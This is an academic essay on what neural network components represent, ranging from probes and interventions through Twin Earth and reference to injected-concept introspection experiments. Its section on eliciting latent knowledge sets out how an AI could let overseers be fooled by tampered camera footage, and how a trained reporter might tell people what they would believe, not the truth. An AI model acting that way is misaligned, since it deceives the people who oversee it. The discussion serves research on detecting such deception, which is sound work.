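Removing the information that one probe detects can also change the output of another. Suppose a model has two activations, *x* and *y*. A probe for whether the subject is singular outputs *x*, and a probe for the sentence's grammatical structure outputs *x* + *y*. If the activations are (3, 1), the probes output 3 and 4. Projecting out the first probe's direction changes the activations to (0, 1), so the probes output 0 and 1. If the model then chooses the wrong verb, we don't know whether losing the information about the subject or the structure caused the error. Changing the activations to (0, 4) would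 be a better test, because the first probe would output 0 and the second would still output 4.

The problem is worse for rival contents that apply to nearly all the same inputs. "Dog" and "dog, or horse in bad light" give the same label to almost every photograph, so probes for them would find almost the same direction. Removing one would also remove the other, and the experiment would appear to show that the network uses both.

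Harding suggests three ways to improve the experiment. Researchers can train probes for the rival properties and penalise any intervention that changes those probes' predictions. They can compare the intervention's effect with that of a random change of the same size. They can run the experiment only on inputs where one rival property occurs without the other. If two properties were correlated throughout training and no intervention can change one without the other, she thinks there may be no fact about which of them the network represents.

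Replacing a model's activations on one input with its activations on another, as Huang and colleagues did with year neurons, requires no probe. But Harding points out that this assumes the model represents the second input correctly. If BERT wrongly represents "waltzes" as a verb, copying in activations from a similar sentence corrects the error only if BERT did not make the same error in that sentence.

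### Three levels of use

Baker and colleagues sort the definitions of representation that researchers already use into three levels and compare what each allows us to conclude, without choosing one definition. In one example, they suppose for the sake of argument that an electrical outlet that looks like a face produces the same activity as a real face in the fusiform face area, a brain region that responds strongly to faces.

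| Level | What makes a state a representation | Typical test | What the outlet shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Information | It carries information about something | Correlation | The state represents "face or outlet", so there is no error |
| 2. Usable | The information is relevant to a goal, in a format the system could use, or both | Linear probe | There is an error if the goal is to identify people |
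| 3. Used | It affects later processing or behaviour | Stimulation, damage or removal | There is an error if it makes the person act as if a face were there |

Baker and colleagues stress that the higher levels suit different questions and are not more correct. At Level 2, whether the component's response to the outlet counts as an error depends on the goal the researcher has chosen. If the goal were to find anything that looks like a face, perhaps for an artist, the same activity would be correct.

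Even evidence of how the brain uses a component doesn't settle what the component represents. Frogs reportedly attack cardboard cutouts that share only the general shape and movement of worms. This suggests that the frog's brain uses shape and movement to catch prey, and it rules out the possibility that the brain is detecting features only real worms have. But Millikan never claimed that the frog detects nutrition, so she can still say that the frog represents food and that the cardboard fools it. Baker and colleagues note that the debate between "frog food" and "small moving objects" continues decades after researchers established what the cells do.

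What a state represents can also depend on who or what uses it. To a baby, distress may represent only the baby's own condition, but to the baby and parent together it represents a need for help. In a network, the next layer, the whole model, or a researcher with a probe might use the state.

Harding's conditions cover all three levels, since her information test uses probes that are often linear and her use test requires an intervention. Timo Freiesleben's definition combines Levels 1 and 3. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (Freiesleben, 2023) proposed that part of a model represents a concept if it is active on instances of the concept and removing or manipulating it takes away or changes the concept's role in the prediction. The 2026 version, which *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* adopts as a working hypothesis, has the same two conditions.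 For example, a part represents addition if it is active whenever the network adds and the network can no longer do ordinary addition without it.

This definition is useful for rejecting bad candidates. Freiesleben uses it to argue that single neurons rarely represent human concepts, because many are only weakly active on instances of the concept and do not have its functional role. But the definition sets no condition on inputs that are not instances. The latent that activates on both "coffee" and "coffin" could satisfy it for both concepts, if suppressing the latent also changed what the model wrote about coffee. There would then be two correct answers to what the latent represents, or one disjunctive answer, and we could not call its activation on either word a mistake.

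### Information that only the experimenter has

A probe depends on labels that the researcher supplies. In *Is coding a relevant metaphor for the brain?* (2018), the neuroscientist Romain Brette argues that a similar dependence undermines much of what his field says about neural codes, because a code is informative only to someone who already knows what its elements refer to. An experimenter who shows an animal a tilted bar knows the angle and can record which firing rates go with which angles, but the animal's brain has only the firing.

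He also argues that such codes depend on details of the experiment that can't be determined from the firing rate. Suppose a cell fires faster when a bar is brighter or closer to vertical. If the experimenter keeps the brightness constant, she can work out the angle from the firing rate. Outside the laboratory, the same rate could come from a dim vertical bar or a bright tilted one.

Brette (2019), in *Neural coding*, answers a commentary on his earlier article by de Wit and colleagues, who agreed that what an experimenter can decode is often irrelevant and proposed asking what the brain itself could decode. Brette objects that "decode" is still a metaphor here. A decoder turns a signal back into the original message, but the brain never turns its activity back into the angle of a bar and only produces more activity and eventually movement.

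In *Extrinsic and intrinsic representations*, Lehky and Sereno offered a different reply. They agreed that extrinsic codes, which relate a cell's activity to something outside the brain, have a problem. They proposed intrinsic codes instead, which consist of relations among the responses of whole populations of cells. For example, the response to a dog may be closer to the response to a wolf than to the response to a chair, which is a fact about the brain's own states. Brette answers that it is again the observer who notices this relation. The responses stand in the relation without representing it, and the proposal doesn't explain how the brain could use it.

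Brette's answer is only partly convincing for networks. A similarity matrix compares states from different inputs, and a network processing one photograph has no access to its states for the others, so in that sense only the researcher has the matrix. But later layers usually respond similarly to similar states, so the intrinsic relations among states affect what the network does even though no part of it uses the matrix. These relations still don't show which objects the states are about, because different sets of objects can share the same relations. A ring of seven points, for example, could stand for the days of the week or for seven bus stops.

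Theories based on consumers have a better answer to the worry about decoding, because the mechanism that fires a frog's tongue only has to act in a way that succeeds when food is present, without translating anything. In Harding's use test, the researcher likewise checks whether the output changes, and no inner reader has to understand the activations. Brette's objection is strongest against claims based on correlation alone, including those based on a successful probe. It still partly applies to the use test, since the researcher chooses the property to remove and decides what counts as a worse output. Wu requires that a misrepresentation be a failure by the standards of the system's own organisation, not just a mismatch that an observer notices.

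### The diamond and the camera

Researchers face the distance problem in practice when they want to know whether an AI system is telling them the truth. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The AI predicts what a camera in the vault will show after each possible action, and people choose actions whose predicted video looks good. A thief could steal the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. The video would still look good, even if the AI had worked out that the diamond was gone.

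Suppose researchers find a component that is active whenever the diamond is safely in the vault. It might track the diamond or only the camera image of one:

| Situation | If it tracks the diamond | If it tracks the image |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond present, camera working | Active | Active |
| Diamond stolen, camera working | Inactive | Inactive |
| Diamond stolen, picture in front of the camera | Inactive | Active |
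| Diamond present, lens covered | Active | Inactive |

Ordinary data contain only the first two situations, so collecting more would not help. Researchers need cases in which the camera image does not match whether the diamond is there, and they need a way to check on the diamond without the camera. For example, they could stage thefts themselves or open the vault and look.

Researchers could also test how the AI uses the component. Suppose the AI predicts both the video and what a visitor will find on opening the vault. When there is a picture in front of the camera, researchers could raise the component's activation while keeping the AI's other information about the camera image the same, as Harding's use test requires. If the AI then predicts that the visitor will find a diamond, the component probably tracks the diamond. If only the predicted video changes, it probably tracks the image.

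Adding sensors makes the problem harder to notice without removing it. If the vault also has a scale, the component might track "the camera shows a diamond and the scale reads 50 grams". If a thief left a glass copy of the right weight, this description would still be true with the diamond gone, but we could then add a test for glass to it. Christiano and colleagues take this to its limit by imagining a second system, the reporter, trained to answer questions about the vault from the AI's internal activations. One possible reporter answers with what the AI knows. Another answers with what a human would conclude from the available evidence. The two give the same answers whenever the human is right, so training on cases that people can judge correctly does not favour the honest reporter. If the training data include cases in which people were fooled, training favours the second.

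Theories of function suggest that the AI's own components may be more likely than the reporter to represent the diamond itself. If a guard walks in front of the diamond, an AI that tracks the diamond can predict that it will reappear when the guard moves away. Tracking the diamond therefore helps explain the AI's success at predicting video, which on Shea's account is a reason to say that the component that tracks the diamond also represents it. Training rewards the reporter for matching human judgements, so on the same account its answers may represent only what people would think.

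Fabien Roger, Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) built four datasets for this kind of problem in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, including a text version of the vault. The task is to determine whether the measurements all indicate that the outcome occurred because it did occur or because something interfered with them. Their methods did better than simple baselines on most of the datasets, but none came close to solving the task on all of them.

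*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) is more encouraging. The researchers trained language models to make systematic errors when the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt and to answer correctly when "Alice" did. They then trained linear probes on activations from Alice's prompts and applied them to Bob's. The models were much worse at separating true from false statements in Bob's prompts than in Alice's, and the best probing method recovered 89% of that difference, or 75% when the questions were harder than those used to train the probe. The activations therefore contained information about the right answer even when the model gave a wrong one. But Alice was always right in these data, so a probe that tracked what Alice would say would have done as well as one that tracked the truth.

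## Whether content depends on the object itself

Even when we know which object a state is about, we can ask whether that particular object is part of the state's content. Suppose tests show that a component tracks the diamond in the vault and not the camera image. A thief then swaps the diamond for another with the same cut, weight and colour, and the component stays active. The component is now wrong if it represents that the original diamond is in the vault, but still right if it represents only that there is a diamond in the vault. Philosophers have argued about this question for thoughts and words since the 1970s, and several now apply the same arguments to AI.

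### Twin Earth and arthritis

Thinkers who are exact internal duplicates must share any narrow content, but their wide content can differ because it also depends on their surroundings or history. The best-known argument for wide content comes from Hilary Putnam (1975), who imagined a planet identical to Earth except that its rivers and lakes are filled with XYZ, a different compound that looks and tastes like water. In 1750, before anyone knew the chemistry, Oscar says "Water is wet" on Earth and his duplicate says the same on Twin Earth. Putnam argued that Oscar's word refers to H₂O and his twin's to XYZ, since the twin has never encountered H₂O. Because the two men are the same inside, their internal states cannot be enough to determine what their words refer to. Other philosophers extended the argument to beliefs, holding that Oscar believes that water is wet while his twin has a belief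 about XYZ.

The men could not be exact duplicates, because human bodies are mostly water. Putnam had other examples that avoid this problem, such as one that swaps aluminium and molybdenum. The argument also assumes that people in 1750 used "water" for one kind of stuff with a common hidden nature. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Narrow Mental Content*, if some of what people called water had turned out to be H₂O and some XYZ, the word would have applied to both.

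Tyler Burge (1979) argued that content can also depend on other people. In his example, a man believes he has arthritis in his thigh, which is false because arthritis affects only joints. Burge then imagined the same man, with the same bodily history, in a community that uses "arthritis" for rheumatoid ailments in general. There he believes he has one of those ailments in his thigh, which could be true. The two cases differ only in how the people around him use the word. Burge gave similar examples about sofas and contracts, so the argument isn't limited to substances with a hidden chemistry. Gabriel Segal replied that someone who thinks arthritis can occur in the thigh doesn't have the concept of arthritis. On Segal's view, the man has a different concept, for which English has no word, and he would have it in both communities.

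### Arguments for narrow content

Jerry Fodor (1987) argued that the content that explains Oscar's behaviour must be content he shares with his twin. We explain what people do by the content of their beliefs and desires, and a thing's power to cause effects seems to be intrinsic to it. An astronaut who can lift 100 kilograms on the Moon is not necessarily stronger than someone who cannot lift them on Earth, because we should compare the two in the same place. When Oscar and his twin are compared in the same place, they have the same causal powers.

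Burge replied that we often classify causal powers by a thing's normal surroundings. We would distinguish a heart from a similar organ whose function is to pump waste, even if a surgeon could replace one with the other. Fodor later gave up the view that psychology needs narrow content. His earlier argument is still attractive for networks because researchers can run the comparison he imagined. If two models have the same weights, raising the same latent by the same amount changes their outputs in the same way, wherever the models are and whatever their training text was about. Burge could accept this and still say that the latents differ in content, as the two organs differ in function.

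A second argument appeals to introspection. Suppose Oscar moves to Twin Earth and stays for decades. His thoughts about "water" plausibly come to be about XYZ, but he never notices a change. If we can tell by introspection whether two of our thoughts have the same content, then the content we introspect is not wide. Burge answered that we can know what we are thinking without being able to tell whether it is the same as what we thought years ago.

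An interpretability researcher is in much the same position as Oscar, because no measurement of a model's weights and activations would reveal whether the lakes described in its training text contained H₂O or XYZ.

The third argument comes from Saul Kripke's puzzle about Pierre, who grows up in France and forms a belief he expresses as "Londres est jolie" ("London is pretty"). He later moves to London, learns English there, and concludes that "London is not pretty", without realising that "Londres" and "London" name the same city. The wide contents of his beliefs contradict each other, yet Pierre has made no error of reasoning. Many philosophers conclude that his beliefs also have narrow contents, which are compatible. At the very least, the case shows that content involves more than which object a thought is about.

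### Thoughts that need their object

Gareth Evans, in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), and John McDowell, in several papers from the late 1970s on, made a stronger claim about thoughts of particular things. Someone on the shore looks at a bridge and thinks, "That bridge is red." On their view, this thought would not exist without that bridge. If another bridge exactly like it had stood there, the person would have had a different thought, though it would have felt the same.

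Their main reason is that the thought is true only if this very bridge is red. Without a bridge, no object's colour could make the thought true or false. Evans added Bertrand Russell's requirement that to think about a thing, we must know which thing it is. A causal link, like the one between a photograph and the twin it shows, is not enough. The person looking at the bridge knows which bridge it is because she can see it and tell where it is.

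The view has an answer to Kripke's puzzle because it holds that the object is only part of the content. Gottlob Frege pointed out that "the morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to Venus, but that someone can understand both phrases without knowing this. He used the word "sense" for the way an expression presents its object. For Evans and McDowell, Pierre's two beliefs present London in two different ways, and he could not think of London in either way if it did not exist.

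### The hallucinated bridge

The hardest case for this view is a man who hallucinates a bridge in the fog. He says "That bridge is red" and gets out his camera, as he would if he saw one. The view implies that he lacks the thought he thinks he has, and Evans and McDowell accept this. He still has other thoughts, such as the false belief that there is a red bridge ahead of him.

Harold Noonan objected in the 1980s that these other thoughts already explain why he gets out the camera. Someone who sees a bridge has them too, so the thought that depends on the bridge seems to add nothing to the explanation. Christopher Peacocke replied that we often want to explain how an action relates to a thing. The person who sees the bridge points her camera at it, and if it had stood further north she would have pointed the camera further north. The hallucinating man is not pointing his camera at any bridge.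 But we could also explain this difference by combining thoughts that both people share with the fact that one of them is receiving light from a bridge. The disagreement is then over whether the bridge is part of the thought itself or a separate part of the explanation.

Descriptive theories avoid the problem by treating the content as a description. Oscar's concept of water might amount to "the clear, odourless liquid that falls from the sky and fills the lakes around here". His twin has the same description, but "around here" makes it fit a different liquid. The hallucinating man's thought becomes "the bridge in front of me is red", which has content even though no bridge fits the description. However, words like "liquid" and "lake" may have wide contents, so the description may not be narrow. Descriptions can also fit the wrong thing. If a hidden mirror shows the man a bridge that is behind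 him, "the bridge in front of me" could fit another bridge behind the mirror instead of the one he sees.

Two-component theories accept both kinds of content. In one version, the narrow component is a rule, *N*, that gives a wide content for each environment in which the thinker might have acquired the concept:

wide content = *N*(environment).

For Oscar's concept of water, *N*(Earth) is H₂O and *N*(Twin Earth) is XYZ, but the rule *N* is the same for both men. Fodor, who proposed a version of this, admitted that we cannot state such a content in English, because English words have wide contents. The rule is also neither true nor false until we supply an environment, so it may not count as content. McDowell objected that if the inner component could be the same whatever lay outside, it would not by itself be about anything. Another version identifies the narrow component with a concept's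 role in reasoning. This works well for "and", but for "water" it is open to Newman's objection that a pattern of relations fits too many things.

### Some object, this object, and the name in the description

Three different claims are easy to confuse in this debate:

1. A state could not have its content unless there were some object for it to be about.
2. A state could not have its content if it were about a different object, even an exact duplicate.
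3. A correct description of the state has to name the object.

A state can need some object without needing any particular one. A "Reserved" sign reserves nothing in a drawer, but it works on any table and means the same thing on each. Demonstrative words such as "that" work similarly. Evans and McDowell accept that the word "that" has one constant meaning but hold that each thought someone expresses with it depends on a particular object.

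Even if a representation's content depends on a particular object, its description doesn't have to name that object. We can correctly describe a photograph of one twin as a photograph of whoever was in front of the camera, or just list its colours.

Naming an object in a description of a state also doesn't show that the state depends on that object. Until 2019, the kilogram was defined as the mass of a metal cylinder kept near Paris. Saying that a man had a mass of 80 kilograms compared him with that cylinder, but his mass would have been the same if nobody had made it. Similarly, a researcher might mention a famous bridge only because doing so is a convenient way to specify a latent's behaviour.

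Twin Earth supports the claim that content depends on a particular substance rather than a lookalike, but it gives weaker support to the claim that content always depends on some real object. People once reasoned about phlogiston, a nonexistent substance that chemists thought burning things gave off. Segal argued that such empty concepts explain what people think and do just as well as concepts of real substances. If so, content that doesn't depend on the environment might explain thoughts about water too.

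### A duplicate Golden Gate Bridge

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, discusses a latent that Anthropic's researchers associated with the Golden Gate Bridge. The latent came from a sparse autoencoder with 34 million latents, trained on Claude 3 Sonnet. It is especially active on text about the bridge and pictures of it, and when the researchers amplified it, the model kept bringing up the bridge. Chalmers notes that other bridges can also activate it, which raises the disjunction problem in our own world, before we consider any duplicates. Let us suppose, though, that the latent represents this one bridge.

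In a hypothetical world, an exact duplicate of the Golden Gate Bridge stands beside a duplicate San Francisco. People there write the same texts and take the same photographs, and engineers train a model on them with the same random seed, so its weights are identical to those of our model. If Twin Earth arguments apply to latents, the latent in that world represents the duplicate bridge, and its content differs from that of our latent.

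Researchers in the other world would label their latent "the Golden Gate Bridge", as ours did, but in their language that name refers to their bridge. Someone comparing both worlds would need two names to say which bridge each latent represents, but not to predict when either latent is active or what happens when someone amplifies it. The description "active on text about a bridge that its writers call 'the Golden Gate Bridge'" is true of both latents, and it contains the name without using it to refer to either bridge.

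Other versions of the case are less clear. If someone sends our model's file to the duplicate world, Putnam's reasoning suggests that the latent still represents our bridge, at least at first, because the training text was about that bridge. A person who moved there would gradually come to think about the other bridge through contact with it, but a model with frozen weights can't learn from such contact, so it is hard to say when, if ever, its latent would come to represent the other bridge. If one world contains both bridges and half of the training text is about each, the latent might represent either of them, like "water" in a world where the lakes hold a mixture.

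Finally, suppose that novelists made up the bridge, but their stories and illustrations happened to produce the same training data. On Evans and McDowell's approach, the latent could not have the content that ours has, just as the hallucinating man could not have the thought of someone who sees a bridge. But the researchers would probably describe it as a latent for a famous fictional bridge, and their evidence for this label would be as good as ours. Labelling a latent in the usual way therefore doesn't commit anyone to its object existing, and evidence from activating inputs and amplification could not show that the object exists.

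### Vectors that mark the second entity

The Golden Gate latent resembles a name because it is associated with the same thing in every text. Language models also contain vectors that resemble demonstratives. To answer questions about a text that mentions several people, a model must track which facts apply to which person. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, studied this with short passages saying that Alice lives in the capital city of France and Bob lives in the capital city of Thailand. The model's task was to name the city where each person lives.

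They proposed that the model gives each pair its own tag, which they called a binding ID, and adds the tag to the activations of both members of the pair. If *e* is a person, *a* a country and *k* the number of the pair, the relevant activations are approximately

person: *f*(*e*) + *b*(*k*)  country: *g*(*a*) + *c*(*k*).

The vectors *f*(*e*) and *g*(*a*) depend on who the person is and what the country is, while the tags *b*(*k*) and *c*(*k*) depend only on which pair the person and country belong to. To answer a question about Bob, the model selects the country whose tag matches his.

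To test this, Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between the first and second tags by averaging over 500 samples. They then swapped the tags on the two countries without changing the countries themselves. In LLaMA 30B, an older model from Meta, accuracy on the original questions fell from at least 99% to at most 3%, because the model now paired Alice with Thailand and Bob with France. Swapping the tags on the people had the same effect. Swapping both made the tags match again and restored accuracy to at least 97%. Random vectors of the same length made almost no difference.

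The tags also worked across tasks. With three pairs of people and countries, accuracy was 88% when the researchers replaced the model's tags with ones estimated from the same task, 71% with tags estimated from questions about coloured shapes, and 31%, about chance, with random vectors. The same vector can therefore mark Bob in one text and a blue circle in another.

This is much like a demonstrative. The philosopher David Kaplan distinguished the rule for a word like "I", that it refers to whoever is speaking, from what the word refers to on a particular occasion. For one of these vectors, the rule might be "the entity introduced second", and the entity it picks out changes from text to text. The vector depends on there being some entity to mark, but not on any particular one, so a complete description of what the vector does would not name an entity.

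The rule "the entity introduced second" describes only part of how a model keeps track of Bob. Feng and Steinhardt found that swapping the two people's positions, by altering the signals that encode where each word is, barely affected the answers, so the tag isn't simply a record of where a word stands in the text. They also found one question-answering task in which the model used a different method. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) tested nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters on ten tasks, and reports that looking up an entity by its place in the order works well for the first and last entities but becomes unreliable in the middle of a long list. There, models also rely on a lexical mechanism, which finds the answer through the word paired with it, and a reflexive one, which points directly to the answer.

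The parallel is also limited because the rule picks out an entity in the text, and Bob may not exist outside it. Paperno (2026), in *Frege in the (Residual) Stream*, compares binding IDs to what linguists call discourse referents, which are like file cards that a reader opens for each person or thing a text introduces, real or fictional. So one cannot tell from the tag on Bob whether the model's state depends on a real person.

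Paperno groups the Golden Gate latent with sense and looks for information about referents elsewhere. With Yingjin Song and Albert Gatt, he studied models that answer questions about pictures, such as "Is the red circle left of the blue square?" They found one direction for an object's location and another for whether the object is the one being asked about or the reference point. Changing the location direction reversed the model's answer in up to 75% to 94% of cases. Paperno treats an object's location as a property of the referent and its role in the question as part of the sense. The experiment supports separating the two. But representing an object's location is different from representing that particular object, since a duplicate in the same place would have the same location.

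### Three ways to allow for the environment

If a model's content is wide, a researcher who has only the model lacks some of the facts that determine that content. Chalmers suggests three responses. Researchers can include facts about the environment among the data they interpret, although it may be unclear which facts matter, and some may be unknown. They can restrict themselves to narrow content, which Chalmers thinks all mental states have in addition to any wide content. Or they can use environmental facts where these are available and relatively narrow descriptions elsewhere, such as "the clear liquid around here" instead of "water". He thinks this would usually lose little explanatory power.

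The compromise is sensible, but "around here" is hard to apply to a language model. Oscar's surroundings are where he lives and drinks, while a model may run in several data centres at once, none of which need be near the lakes or bridges in its training text. A better description would be "the liquid that the writers of the training text called 'water'", which refers to H₂O for a model trained on Earth and to XYZ for one trained on Twin Earth, as a two-component theory requires. This description depends on the history of the text instead of the model's location, and the other two proposals about AI content also give that history a central role.

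### Reference from history

Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, argue that an AI system's content depends on its environment, history and users. They compare looking for that content in the system's computations to looking for a banknote's value in its molecules. They discuss an imaginary system called SmartCredit, which receives a large file of data about an applicant, Lucie, and rates her a high risk. They propose that the file is about Lucie if she is the dominant causal source of the information in it, so the system could refer to her even if all of that information were false.

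The idea of a dominant source comes from Evans's earlier work on names, not from his theory of demonstrative thought. In Evans's example, a boy nicknamed Turnip leaves his village. Years later a man arrives, and the older villagers mistake him for Turnip and call him by that name. At first they are still referring to the boy, but as they learn more about the newcomer, he becomes the dominant source of what they associate with the name, and it comes to refer to him.

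On this approach, the Golden Gate latent would represent our bridge in our world and the duplicate in the other, because a different bridge is the source of the text in each case. But Cappelen and Dever also think that the dominant source depends partly on what the people interpreting the system want to know. Suppose a system trained on data about the US economy relies increasingly on figures from California. Whether "the economy is doing well" is about the country or the state may depend on how users will apply the answer. They accept that a file's referent could therefore change while its information stays the same. This is plausible for a report that people use to make decisions, but less so for a latent deep inside a model, whose content could then change without any change in the model or the bridge.

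Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argue in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2024) that models can inherit reference from people. Suppose Luke reads that Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete, knows nothing else about Peano, and repeats the claim. The claim is false, since Gödel proved this, but it is still about Peano, because Luke got the name from people who use it for Peano. A language model gets its words in the same way. Each word in its input has a history of use that connects it to its referent, and Mandelkern and Linzen suggest that this may be enough for the model's words to refer.

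Gary Ostertag, in *Language Models and Externalism*, replies that history alone doesn't explain reference even for people. It can explain why "water" refers to H₂O and not to XYZ, since only H₂O was involved in the word's history. But it can't explain why "water" doesn't refer to oxygen, which was involved whenever H₂O was. The history of "the Golden Gate Bridge" also leads back to the bridge's towers and cables as well as to the whole bridge. Mandelkern and Linzen could answer that English speakers have somehow settled what their words refer to, and that a model only needs to inherit the result.

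They would still have to say what inheriting it requires. Kripke held that someone who learns a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person they learned it from. If he had heard the name "Napoleon" and given it to his pet aardvark, he would not have been referring to the emperor. Mandelkern and Linzen think any such intention must be very undemanding, but they leave open whether a model can have it. Ostertag agrees that a model's words could in principle refer if the model had such intentions or if reference didn't need them, but he doubts both.

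### The argument that model outputs are meaningless

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that reference requires intentions and that models lack the right kind. When someone says "A bat is stuck in the window", whether she means an animal or a piece of sports equipment depends on what she intends. If she believes it is an animal, but everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat, what she said is false, although her listeners would naturally take it as true. Hattiangadi and Schoubye extend this from ambiguous words to all words, because any string of letters could mean something else in another possible language. The intentions need not be conscious. The speaker only needs to have a concept of the animal that explains her choice of word.

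They argue that models lack even these intentions, partly because a model encodes "bat" as the same vector whatever the word means. This is true only of the model's first step. Each layer then adds information from earlier words, so the state at "bat" differs between a passage about caves and one about cricket. This difference could affect which words the model writes next, much as they say a speaker's concept does, though it isn't yet an intention. The mistake doesn't affect their other reasons, such as the claim that training rewards a model only for predicting tokens.

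Hattiangadi and Schoubye end with a case that resembles the duplicate bridge. In it, a community speaks English*, which has the same grammar as English but wildly different meanings, and its texts have the same statistical patterns as English texts. A model trained on those texts would plausibly learn the same weights and give the same outputs as one trained on English. Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that models respond to patterns in text and not to whether anyone could understand it. The case shows that the weights do not determine what the words mean. But Cappelen and Dever would expect that, since on their view the two models' outputs differ in meaning because different communities produced the texts. To conclude from this case that the outputs mean nothing, we would already have to accept that meaning requires intentions.

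Even if the argument succeeds, it applies to the sentences a model produces, and a component inside the model might have content without them. On Millikan's theory, a frog's visual cells represent food, and on Neander's they represent small dark moving things, although the frog has no language. Such theories could allow a latent to represent the Golden Gate Bridge even if the words "Golden Gate Bridge" in the model's output referred to nothing.

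## Which uses of interpretability need the referent

How much a description of a component must contain depends on what the description is for. An engineer can check whether a component has started to behave strangely without knowing whether it represents the Golden Gate Bridge or a duplicate of the bridge, but checking whether a model is lying requires knowing what its components represent.

### Flagging unusual activity

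Detecting unusual internal activity requires the least knowledge of what a component represents. Suppose a neuron's activation averages 2 in ordinary use, with a standard deviation of 0.5. An activation of 6 is (6 − 2)/0.5 = 8 standard deviations above average, and a program can flag it without any description of what the neuron responds to. Someone then has to look at the input to find out whether the cause was an attack, a fault or an uncommon kind of text, such as a passage in Welsh.

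In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) gave OLMo 3 32B, an open language model, lists of nine short sentences and added a large vector to its activations on one sentence in each list. Half of the vectors corresponded to concepts and half were random directions. The researchers then trained a linear probe on the activations at the end of the prompt to identify which sentence they had added the vector to. It was right 99.1% of the time, compared with 11.1% by chance. Even on an untrained model with random weights, the probe was right 37.2% of the time.

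The task was easy because the added vector was four times as long as a typical state and the probe was trained on labelled examples of the same kind of change. A real fault might be much subtler. But the labels were only the numbers 1 to 9, so the probe needed no information about content.

### Asking a model about injected concepts

The model itself can also answer questions about such changes. Early in pretraining, OLMo did no better than chance at identifying which sentence had changed, but the finished base model was right 89.6% of the time. Does a model that succeeds at this detect only that something is different, or also what is different?

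In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude models in experiments he first released in 2025. To get a vector for bread, he recorded a model's activations on "Tell me about bread", just before its answer, and subtracted the average activations for other words. He then told the model that researchers could inject "thoughts" into its network, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. On some trials, he added the bread vector to the activations while the model read the question and answered. A trial was a success only if the model gave a coherent answer, claimed a detection before mentioning bread, and named the right concept.

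Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. Anthropic's publicly released models made no false claims in 100 trials without an injection. The order of the answer matters because a model that had already written about bread could infer the injection from its own words.

Lindsey requires an introspective report to be accurate, to depend causally on the state it describes, and not to rely on the model reading its own output. The report must also come from an internal representation of the state, rather than simply translate the state into words. He acknowledges that he did not demonstrate this last condition directly. The yes-or-no question provides indirect evidence for it, since a tendency to say "bread" doesn't by itself lead to the answer "yes".

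Failures were more common than successes. After one injection of "ocean", the model denied detecting anything and added that the ocean remained calm. Random vectors produced a claimed detection in only 9 of 100 trials, and only at much greater strength. The words the model then claimed to notice had no obvious pattern.

### Detecting a change without identifying it

A model that names the right concept may still have no access to it. Adding a vector for bread makes the word "bread" more likely whatever the question, so the model could detect that something was odd, answer "yes", and then say "bread" only because the vector made that word more likely. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, argue that this is what happens. In content-agnostic introspection, the model detects that something has changed but lacks the access to the injected concept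 that content-sensitive introspection would give it.

A replication of Lindsey's experiment tested 821 concepts on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Neither model produced any false positives. Depending on the layer, Qwen detected the injection in 3.6% to 53.9% of its coherent answers, but named the right concept in only 1.3% to 13.9%.

Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3%. If the models had partial access to the content, we would expect an injection of "trumpets" to produce guesses of other instruments fairly often. Instead, the wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete and pleasant things.

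Lederman and Mahowald also found that they could change identification without changing detection much. In one experiment, they replaced the model's earlier reply, "Ok", with the concept word, such as "Bread". This raised Qwen's rate of correct identification by up to 17.7 percentage points and its detection rate by up to 11.4, and identification rose more than detection at every layer. In another, they stopped the injection before the model began its answer. Detection hardly changed, but Qwen mentioned the right concept much less often when the injection was in a middle or late layer. The timing of the guesses fits the same explanation, since wrong guesses appeared about 12 words into an answer and correct ones about 15 to 43 words in, depending on the layer.

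Their controls show that a "yes" can be weak evidence that Qwen detected an injection. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to say that another model had received an injection as that it had received one itself, so the researchers concentrated on layers where the two rates differed. Even at those layers, injections at one setting led Qwen to say it felt as though it had hands in 29% of cases and, in 16.3%, to agree that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Both rates were lower than the rate of "yes" answers to the real question, so some of the effect remains.

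*Latent Introspection* (2026) offers evidence for content-sensitive introspection. As Lederman and Mahowald describe it, the researchers injected a concept early in a conversation and then stopped, and the model's stored activations still contained information that distinguished this concept from others on a list. Lederman and Mahowald reply that an injection can leave traces that the model never recognises as the content of an injection. This seems right to me, but they could say the same about almost any experiment in which the model names the concept, so content-sensitive introspection will be hard to demonstrate with such experiments.

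Evidence from inside the network mostly supports them. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which Lindsey co-wrote, found largely separate mechanisms for detection and identification in Gemma 3 27B. Detection begins with a very large number of transcoder units that each respond to injections in certain directions. Some are specific to a concept, such as one for geological terms that responds to an injection of "granite". Together, these early units suppress a common set of later units that otherwise promote the answer "No". Information about the concept is therefore present at the start, but injections of very different concepts affect the answer through the same later units.

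### Injections and other oddities

A "yes" could also have less interesting causes. *Introspection or entropy?* reports that, in open models, injections made "yes" more likely even for questions such as whether the Earth is flat. Lindsey found no such increase for unrelated questions in Opus 4.1. Morris and Plunkett, in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, warn that an injection might cause a correct report without the model recognising its altered state. For example, the vector might incline the model to talk about bread, and saying "yes" would let it do so. When Lindsey used a prompt that invited the model to discuss any concept it liked if it detected nothing, the model still detected the injection in 18% of 50 trials. The "apple" answers also count against this explanation, since a model that said "yes" to talk about bread should not then talk about apples.

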